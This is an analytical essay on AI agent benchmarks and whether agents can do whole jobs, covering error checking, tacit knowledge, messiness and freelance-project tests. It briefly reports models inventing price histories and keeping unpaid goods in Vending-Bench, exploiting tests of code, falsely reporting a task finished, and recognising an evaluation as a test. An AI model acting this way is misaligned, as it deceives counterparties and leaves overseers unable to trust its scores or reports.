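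The current version is harder. It lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is now the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515, give or take $1,074, a narrow range that suggests few of its runs failed badly. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those balances include dishonest gains. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

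Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best average. The difference seems to come more from mediocre trading than from collapse. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), says that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model recognised the test, recalled the paper about it and suspected that the suppliers and complaints were tricks. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Overpaying for every order reduces profit all year without ending the run. The half-life model counts only success and failure, so it doesn't capture such losses.

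Andon Labs has since moved on to real businesses that AI models think up and run themselves. In December 2026, eight of the businesses listed in its *Make Me a Million-Bench* had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to conclude much from these results.

### What happens if somebody catches the errors

In the half-life model, any mistake makes the whole task fail. People make mistakes and still finish long projects, because they or their colleagues notice most of them in time to fix them. If agents could do the same, the length of the work would matter much less.

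Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and a check after the step catches a share c of the errors. The agent redoes the step whenever the check catches an error. Assuming that the check never rejects correct work and that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, the step ends up right with probability

(1 − e) / (1 − ec)

With an error rate of 10% and 100 steps, the results are:

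| Share of errors caught after each step | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 38,000 |
| 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 89% |
| All | 100% |

A check after each step that catches 90% of errors lengthens the half-life from about 7 steps to 63, but the errors that escape still build up. If the check is perfect, no errors escape, so there is no half-life, and the agent needs about 111 attempts at single steps, on average, to complete all 100. If the perfect check came only at the end, the agent would have to repeat all 100 steps about 38,000 times on average.

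Mathematical proofs can be checked almost perfectly if they are written formally. In a formal proof, every statement and step is in a language that a computer can read, and a program called a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. In 2026, two projects used this method to complete very long pieces of work with teams of AI agents.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof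 of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents supervised by one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

Neither project could have succeeded if errors had built up at anything like the rates in the table's first row. They could succeed because a formal proof splits into lemmas, smaller results that each have an exact statement. One agent can prove a lemma while another uses it, because the second agent needs only the statement. If an attempted proof contains a mistake, the checker rejects it before anyone builds on it, and an agent tries again. Failed attempts elsewhere don't undo a lemma that has already passed.

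The product rule still applies to the result, since a proof needs every one of its lemmas. But a failed attempt only means spending time on another. This is about as close as long work comes to satisfying the decomposition assumption, because the checker makes the parts independent.

Even here, the checker does not cover the whole job. It can't check whether a definition means what mathematicians intend, so a mistake there could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, but the computer can check the thousands of steps in between. People also have to choose the theorem and a route to it, and in both examples mathematicians had already published a proof to follow.

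Most ordinary work lacks a check this good. Software probably comes closest, because programmers can run automatic tests after every change. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed some of METR's tests by exploiting them. In bookkeeping, the two sides of the accounts must balance, but they still balance when a payment has gone to the wrong supplier.

The same job often has both good and bad checks. The vending machine's operator can get an exact count of the stock at any time, but needs weeks of sales to tell whether a drink is overpriced, and in the simulation those sales also depend on the weather and the day of the week. A receptionist can compare a booking with the calendar at once, but may never find out that a visitor left dissatisfied.

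An agent's review of its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. Chen and co-authors cite research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside evidence. The Villanova group cites work showing that a second agent also adds little if it sees only what the first one saw. The reviewer needs something new to look at, such as the stock list, the original instructions or the customer's reply.

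## How much depends on context, colleagues and judgment?

A stock list or a customer's reply helps an agent only if the agent can access it. Experienced employees also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, some of which they couldn't put into words.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He called such knowledge tacit. His examples include picking out a friend's face in a crowd, which people do without being able to say how, and cycling. Riders stay upright by steering into a fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given lean, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any of them know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

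David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) argues that some work had resisted automation because the people who did it well followed rules they could not state. Programmers could write down the rules for routine clerical and production work, but not for cleaning a hotel room or persuading a client. This helps to explain why employment had grown in both well-paid professional jobs and badly paid service jobs while shrinking in middle-paid jobs.

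Machine learning gets around the problem because a program can infer the rules from examples. In 2014, Autor described a disagreement about how well this would work. Some researchers expected more data and computing power to be enough, while others suspected that such programs would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. The optimists' prediction has held up much better since. Language models routinely write tactful refusals, for example, even though nobody has written a complete set of rules for them. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor describes AI as able to learn by example and master work without explicit instructions.

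*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, based on what it had learned from records of earlier conversations. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled workers improved most, while the best workers gained little. The paper's explanation is that the assistant passed on habits of the best workers that were not written in any manual.

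But those habits were visible in the recorded conversations. A receptionist may know that one regular visitor always says there is no hurry and then complains to the director after ten minutes. Anyone could state that in a sentence, so it isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, but an agent couldn't learn it by training on data from other receptions. It could find out by asking, if it knew there was something to ask about. Some local knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as when a particular manager's "fine" means no. An agent would need examples to learn that, and a single workplace may not provide many.

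### A newcomer's two hours

Tests of agents exclude local knowledge by design. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents, and writes tasks that need no background, so that the comparison is fair. Its two-hour tasks are therefore those that take a newcomer, rather than an experienced employee, two hours.

Familiarity with a project seems to matter more than ordinary differences between skilled people. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the spread between people on METR's tasks would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In METR's small comparison, contractors took at least five times as long as the maintainers of its software, a gap more than twice as large.

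The choice of reference person can also change how fast AI appears to improve. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from public software projects. Its listed times are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The researchers found that contractors needed longer than the listed times, particularly for the easiest problems.

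Suppose, for example, that a small bug takes an insider 5 minutes to fix and a newcomer 50, while a large feature takes the insider 8 hours to build and the newcomer 16. A model that progresses from fixing the bug to building the feature has improved 96-fold by the insider's times but only 19-fold by the newcomer's, although it has done the same work.

Kwa and co-authors also give a reason to think that longer horizons will eventually solve the problem of context. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about that long, though they cite a report that onboarding can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. An AI that could handle a month of work might plausibly learn its way around a company as a new employee does. But a one-month horizon measured on self-contained tasks would not establish this, because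 those tasks don't involve learning about a company.

### Scoring messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks differ from real work. They listed 16 features that make work messy and scored each task by how many it had. The features include scarce resources, irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change while the agent works, real-time coordination with others, and a need to look for information that the instructions don't mention.

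Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. For each extra point of messiness, their success rate was about 8% lower than length alone would predict. The failures the researchers read fit this pattern, with agents struggling most when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and points out that no model in the 2025 data succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now far behind the best.

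However, success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and the researchers found no plateau that affected only the messier half. If that continues, messiness will delay progress but not stop it. For example, if messiness cuts an agent's horizon to an eighth, the agent is three doublings behind. That is a delay of 21 months if horizons double every seven months, or 11 months at the faster rate reported in 2026.

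But even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Similar trends among fairly tidy tasks are weak evidence about much messier ones. Kwa and co-authors accept this, and do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

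### Code that passes the tests

A program scored all the tasks in that study, and METR has since checked what automatic scoring misses. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from two large public software projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR's reviewers read the code as if deciding whether to accept it, they found none of it ready to use. The code lacked its own tests or proper documentation, or it ignored the project's formatting conventions.

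The reviewers estimated that the agent's code that passed needed 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original human work had taken about 1.3 hours. A programmer who could tell which attempts had passed would still save about two-thirds of the time on those. The automatic score was misleading only if someone read it as the share of tasks that no longer needed a programmer.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* reported a larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code and would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. The blog post *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes this result as a sign of a wide gap between tidy tests and real software work, where correctness is ambiguous and no one rules on what is correct.

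Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges either. When METR showed them human-written code that their projects had accepted, they approved only 68% of it, and the figure of one half allows for this. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally receive comments from the reviewer and revise the code. METR thought that better instructions and a chance to respond might fix many of the faults. Formatting conventions, for example, are easy to state once somebody complains about them. METR did not conclude that agents were unable to satisfy maintainers.

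### Judgment without an answer key

Some work has no tests to pass, and even experts may need a long time to decide whether it is good. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the full title of their November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and they included two tests of judgment relevant to AI research.

In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent without being useful to METR. Together they suggest that the models' designs have clearly improved over the year but have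 had little practical value so far.

The test probably measures context as well as judgment. METR's researchers know which designs they have already tried, which they have the resources to run and which questions they need to answer in their next report. Without that knowledge, even an outsider with excellent judgment might propose evaluations that METR has no use for. If judges scored designs from newly hired researchers alongside the models' designs, without knowing which were which, the results would help to separate the effects of context from those of judgment.

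In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task depends much less on local knowledge, because everything the model needs is in the argument and in what it has already read. The result is therefore better evidence that models lack something besides access to local knowledge.

A similar test shows how researchers can score such answers without an answer key. Anthropic published a suite of three tests of reasoning in areas such as philosophy, where practical feedback is scarce. In one, called LMCA, models rate critiques of arguments. Experts have rated the same critiques on seven dimensions, such as strength and correctness, and have discussed their large disagreements. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

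The highest score anyone could expect is about 85, an estimate based on some 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. That score corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, so even an excellent judge would account for only 72% of the variation in the ratings. A model that scores below people on a test like this agrees less with the experts than people do, but the experts also disagree with each other. The correlation also ignores a constant bias, so a model that rated every critique far too generously could still get a top score.

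These results fit with what METR learned from AI companies about the agents those companies use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing software or looking for security flaws, when progress is easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at modelling what an adversary would do.

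### Colleagues, real and simulated

Most jobs also involve other people, who may misunderstand a request, reply late or want something different from what they say. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to include such people in a test. It simulates a small software company with a chat program, shared files and a project tracker, and uses a language model to play the colleagues. The 175 tasks come from programming, project management, finance, human resources and other office work, and agents can earn partial credit for finishing some of the steps. The best agent in the original study completed 24% of the tasks. Current agents are much more capable, so that figure is mostly of historical interest.

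One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, and the colleague suggested Chen Xinyi, from another team. The agent never contacted Chen Xinyi and reported the task as finished. But many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with people. Agents did even worse on tasks that used the company's web-based office software than on tasks that used its chat program, and some could not get past a pop-up window.

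*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Sierra, tests how much harder customer service becomes when an agent has to work through someone else, with the rest of the task held constant. In its telephone-company tasks, the agent must get a simulated customer to do some of the steps, such as changing a setting on the customer's own phone. The agent has to work out what the customer can see and give instructions that the customer will follow correctly. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these problems, 18 percentage points fewer than when it controlled everything itself.

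That gap lasted only about two months, until OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 97% of the same problems. The simulated customers were easier to help than real ones, since they could do only a limited set of things and a program could check whether the phone worked at the end. Within those limits, though, models could quickly learn to guide another person.

Working with an equal seems to be harder. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents add different features to the same software. Each agent can do its part independently, but their changes may conflict unless they coordinate. Across more than 600 tasks, success rates were on average 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. Exchanging messages reduced conflicting edits but did not make the pairs more successful.

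Some messages were vague, inaccurate or badly timed. In other cases the agents communicated well but broke their commitments, so one agent built on a change that the other had promised but never made. Agents were also wrong about what their partners were doing, even after the partners had told them. The partners were also language models, so the study doesn't show how agents would treat people. The large computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that dozens of agents can work together productively when they can rely on a proof checker instead of trusting one another's reports.

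These tests cover waiting less than any other part of teamwork, because simulated colleagues normally answer at once. The agent that spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply suggests that this gap matters. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers its result from work that stays open while other people assess it, approve it or contribute to it. Open work requires the agent to keep track, over days or weeks, of what it still has to do and for whom. The paper describes a mobile phone test in which a messaging task counts as complete once the phone's database contains the message. But a receptionist who texts a patient about a changed appointment isn't finished until the patient confirms.

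Real people also have aims of their own. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Employees talked Claude into handing out discount codes. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees and so qualified for the discount, Claude announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed within days. In a second phase, with newer models and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer, the shop largely stopped losing money. Employees could still interest the agent in bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, which US law forbids.

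### Lasting limits or missing access

One reading of this evidence is that tests leave out abilities that models lack and may continue to lack. The other is that agents do badly because nobody has given them the information an employee has, or trained them on this kind of work.

The evidence favours missing access as the explanation for agents' difficulty with local context. On METR's own software, the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times, so unfamiliarity with the project is enough to explain why the agents fell short of the maintainers. The comparison does not show whether agents would catch up after six months on the project, as a contractor would. A model does not automatically remember yesterday's work, so it depends on notes and records. Much of what a maintainer learns in six months comes from conversations that nobody records. Recording more of them is possible,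 but it takes time and some employees will object.

Training also explains a good deal. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML, a machine-learning test in which models had no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup, but says the data are too limited to conclude much. GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 with simulated customers fits this explanation, because a program could check the outcome there too.

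Judgment is harder to train for the same reason it is harder to test, which is that attempts are hard to score. If METR's researchers needed two hours to assess each proposed evaluation, scoring 10,000 attempts would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Choices of research direction are even harder to score, because the result may take a year to arrive and luck will have influenced it. An obvious alternative is to train a model to predict experts' ratings and use it as the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* considers whether the expert ratings in LMCA can also be used to improve models. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn better judgment, or it could learn to write what the judge rates highly, much as agents have learned to exploit tests of code.

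It is too early to call weak judgment a lasting limit. Evaluation designs went from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year, and Autor's sceptics of 2014 also thought that machines would remain unable to handle certain exceptions. But Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify, according to Newsroom America. An employer or forecaster could therefore have a fairly good estimate of how long a software task an agent can handle, but no reliable measure of whether it would choose the right task.

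## What happens when AI agents are given whole projects?

An agent given a whole project to finish must choose at least some of the tasks itself. In an end-to-end test, the agent is graded only on the finished project. In practice, tests differ in how much of a job they include, and the scores of leading agents in 2026 ranged from 3% to 74%. The tests also differ in subject, software and grading, so this range does not show how much harder a project is than its parts.

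### Single products with the context supplied

Each task in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, requires one work product. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them, based on their own work. There are 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote. It receives the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant health standards online and returns a spreadsheet.

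Experts compare the AI's product with a professional's and either choose one or call a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, which gives the usual headline figure of 74%. The model was already ahead of the professionals by this measure, because the score for an even match is 57%, not 100%: two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43%.

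More recent results come from a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which uses head-to-head comparisons to give each model an Elo score. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 led with 1,861 points, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Elo scores don't measure what share of the products would satisfy a client.

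GDPval's tasks come with the information an agent needs, apart from what it can find on the web. Patwardhan and colleagues found that adding context improved the models' results, so agents should do worse when they have to find that context themselves.

### Finding the right files

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests this with work from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days on mock projects, emailing each other and producing spreadsheets and slides, while one of them played the customer. The agents work among the files these teams left behind, an average of 166 per project. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, which requires a share price from a financial model and earnings from a separate set of accounts.

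The 480 tasks take a professional one to two hours on average. They are much shorter than GDPval's, but the best agent in January 2026, which used Gemini 3 Flash, passed only 24.0%. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the top score to about 30%.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, and there are about four per task. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task. If it had met each of four criteria independently at that rate, it would have passed 2.4% of tasks instead of 24%. Some tasks have only one criterion, which explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that an agent that gets one part of a task right tends to get the other parts right too, so assuming independence would greatly underestimate the pass rate on these tasks.

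Retrying helped less than one might expect. Gemini 3 Flash attempted each task eight times. It passed 13.4% of tasks every time and 36.7% at least once, and it failed the other 63.3% on all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 24% chance of success, it would have passed 89% of tasks at least once.

The scores are low partly because the experts tried drafts on leading agents and revised the tasks in response. Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work.

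### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them, mostly bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and were worth about $144,000 in total. In one, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

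Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree 94.4% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two people who each accepted 5% of the work at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success, and they found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects. With a sample that small, up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong, which is more than twice the best agent's automation rate of 2.5%.

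That was the best automation rate in October 2025, achieved by an agent called Manus, and it amounts to six projects worth 1.2% of the total value. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval, but with 240 projects a 95% interval for Fable 5's rate would run from roughly 12% to 21%.

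In the 2025 results, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that evaluators had described in about 400 assessments. A piece of work could have more than one:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at editing and mixing audio, generating images such as logos, writing reports, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts.

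By July 2026 the faults were often subtler. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures.

### All or nothing

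*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work than RLI and replaces most of the human judges with programs. More than 250 professionals submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The collection contains 1,490 assignments in 55 fields, although some are variations on the same work and 323 were still awaiting a final quality check. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board or turn a company's annual report into a structured table.

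The most common way of scoring begins with a condition that the work must meet to earn anything at all. In a manufacturing assignment, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise, with a as the share of the finished surface that lies within 0.3 mm of the correct shape and b as the share within 2 mm, the score is

score = 0.7a + 0.3b

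A part with a = 80% and b = 100% scores 86%. The score is an ordinary weighted sum, except that a collision reduces it to zero, just as a single zero does in Kremer's product. But the main results count only full marks, so a part that scores 86% fails, as does a part with a collision.

In June 2026, the best combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 24.0% of the public assignments outright (Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives an earlier figure of 26.2%). On the hardest of three tiers, it passed none of the 38 assignments, and the average across agents was below 1%. The assignments in that tier were chosen because nearly all agents fail them, so a score near zero shows that some work is still hard for agents, but not how common such work is.

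Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% on the original version, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. On a revised version with 122 public assignments, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in November 2026 with 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Some of that increase comes from the revision, because Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on the new version. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit, over 30 points more than when only full marks count.

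### How much of the gap comes from joining the work up?

The difference between GDPval and the project tests may have causes other than integration, the extra difficulty of combining tasks into a finished whole. Two models have scores on several of the tests, which helps separate integration from those other causes. GPT-5.2's scores are only roughly comparable because its reasoning settings varied between tests.

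| Test | What the agent has to do | Average human time | Rule for success | GPT-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Make one product from supplied material | 7 hours | At least as good as a professional's | 71% | – |
| APEX-Agents | Answer a request using a project's files | 1–2 hours | Every criterion met | 23% | – |
| RLI | Complete a freelance commission | 29 hours | Acceptable and at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% | 15.8% |
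| Agents' Last Exam | Complete a professional workflow | Often days or weeks | Full marks | – | 22% |
| AA-Briefcase | Complete linked tasks in a project of several weeks | – | Every criterion met | – | 3% |

Subject matter is a better explanation than grading for the difference between GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval and its 2.5% on RLI. Grading can't explain much of it, because in both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's. But GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while RLI consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work. RLI left out the content-writing category because AI could already do many of those projects. Including them would raise the automation rate for the same agents.

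Project length explains little about why agents fail. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI did not fall as human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. If agents failed mainly because they could not sustain long work, they would fail more often on longer projects. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The longer projects may happen to be in fields that suit AI, so this doesn't prove that length has no effect. But METR's time horizon would be a poor guide to which of these projects agents can complete.

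The list of faults also suggests that integration was a minor problem on RLI, at least in 2025. Inconsistency between parts, the clearest sign of poor integration, affected 14.8% of the work. Poor quality affected 45.6%, and an agent that draws like a child would also fail a test of drawing alone. Where work was incomplete, the agent may have lost track of the project or been unable to make the missing piece.

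Tools also made the work harder. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on RLI's Linux computers, so agents had to use less capable programs. In Agents' Last Exam, about a third of the public assignments call for graphical software, but the agents often wrote scripts instead. A professional who had to work that way would probably do worse too.

Subject and file format are less convincing explanations for GPT-5.2's low score on APEX-Agents, where the tasks involve office work and 88% need only a written reply. The remaining explanations are that agents had to search through unfamiliar files and meet every criterion, and that the experts preferred tasks that agents found hard. The published results don't show how much each contributes.

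The best evidence that agents do worse when office tasks are linked comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, in which an agent works through four projects week by week, producing 91 spreadsheets, presentations, memos and other documents from thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. Strict grading doesn't fully explain this low score, because on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half of the criteria. But it does make the 3% hard to interpret. An agent that met each of twenty criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all twenty only 12% of the time, although a manager might find most of its work useful.

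Sun and colleagues also looked at why an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had failed. Choosing a wrong strategy accounted for 30% of the failures, gaps in knowledge of the field for 25%, and stopping early or leaving something out for 17%. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that knowledge of the field is the main bottleneck. When a test divides a project into tasks, the agent no longer has to decide how to approach the project or when it is finished. The breakdown is only suggestive, because language models summarised and sorted the failures.

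Whole projects are harder in some fields than in others. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code, and match the original's output exactly. METR found that agents can now complete rewrites of existing software that would take experts days or weeks. This suggests that agents can manage integration when they can check the finished project against an exact standard.

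A cleaner measurement would have agents do each part of a project separately, with correct versions of the earlier parts supplied, and then do the whole project alone. If the same judges accepted 80% of the separate parts but only 10% of the whole projects, researchers could work out how much of the drop came from multiplying the parts' success rates and how much from joining the parts together. Comparing GDPval with RLI cannot separate these two causes, because the benchmarks also differ in almost every other way.

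### From 2.5% to 15.8%

RLI's automation rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months. The rise is far too large to be chance, but the test conditions improved along with the models. In the original tests, agents normally had an hour, and each piece of work cost an average of $2.34 to produce. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use.

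Better tools alone do not explain the rise. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after RLI's designers had lengthened the time limit and installed more software. The critic may have contributed more, since the Center for AI Safety found it especially useful, but the published scores do not separate its effect from that of the newer models. How much each contributed hardly matters to employers, who can use a critic too, but it matters to anyone projecting the trend forward, because introducing a critic can raise scores only once.

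Even if the trend were reliable, the next figure would be very uncertain. Over another nine months, the rate would reach about 29% if it gained the same 13 points again, but about 58% if the odds of success multiplied by the same factor as before. Claude Opus 5.5 does much better than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, so the 15.8% from July probably understates what agents can do on RLI now.

Somebody also has to recognise which results are good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that inspected the files as a client would, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models mostly correctly, so it can be used to track progress, but a client who relied on it would accept a lot of bad work. For example, catching the fake bathroom picture required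 opening the 3D model, and AI judges are weak at using such software for the same reasons as the agents they judge.

If each of Fable 5's attempts used the full $150 limit, one acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $600 for a freelancer. The real cost is lower because most attempts stop before the limit, but that doesn't include the time a person spends checking six pieces of work to find one good one. AI would compare much better for a client who knew in advance which projects suit it.

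### What a finished project leaves out

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents to be more useful, but they argue that even very high scores would not show that AI could replace a profession. Each benchmark task begins with a fixed set of instructions and ends when the agent delivers its work. People in real jobs also have to find out what a client wants, adapt to comments, and know their company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham predict that professionals would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

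The objection seems weaker for RLI, because freelancers often work on separate projects with little knowledge of the client's business. But RLI leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The freelancers who had done the work also supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them about anything unclear. By the time an agent sees a brief, a person has resolved most of the questions that a new client would raise.

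Leaving out the client can also lower the agents' scores. The standard instructions for RLI told them not to ask questions, and they could not revise their work after a person had seen it. A real client who received eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes would have sent it back. A test that allowed questions and revisions might therefore produce higher scores than RLI, even though it would be more like the real job.

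A survey of 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers by Vidgen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of salaried professionals' time such tests leave out. Respondents spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs and the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that could do all the core work would not necessarily leave the other 53% for a person, because some meetings are held only to divide the core work among several people. Others, such as meetings to find out what a client is worried about, would still be necessary.

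## Do firms need AI to do the whole job?

If a job's core work separates easily from the rest, such as meetings, a firm can give the core work to AI and employ fewer people for what remains, even if AI can't do the whole job. Jobs can therefore disappear before AI can do any of them completely, so whole-job competence may be the wrong thing to test.

An office might have ten clerks who each work forty hours a week. If AI takes over tasks that fill 40% of their time, six people can do the remaining 240 hours of work, even though AI can't replace any one clerk. The firm could dismiss four of them. If two clerks leave every year anyway, it could instead stop replacing them and get down to six in two years without layoffs. If orders grow by two-thirds, the firm would need all ten again, and only the content of their work would change.

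These outcomes affect different statistics. Layoffs push up unemployment among clerks. A hiring freeze reduces job advertisements and mostly hurts people who have never been clerks. If only the work changes, both figures may stay the same.

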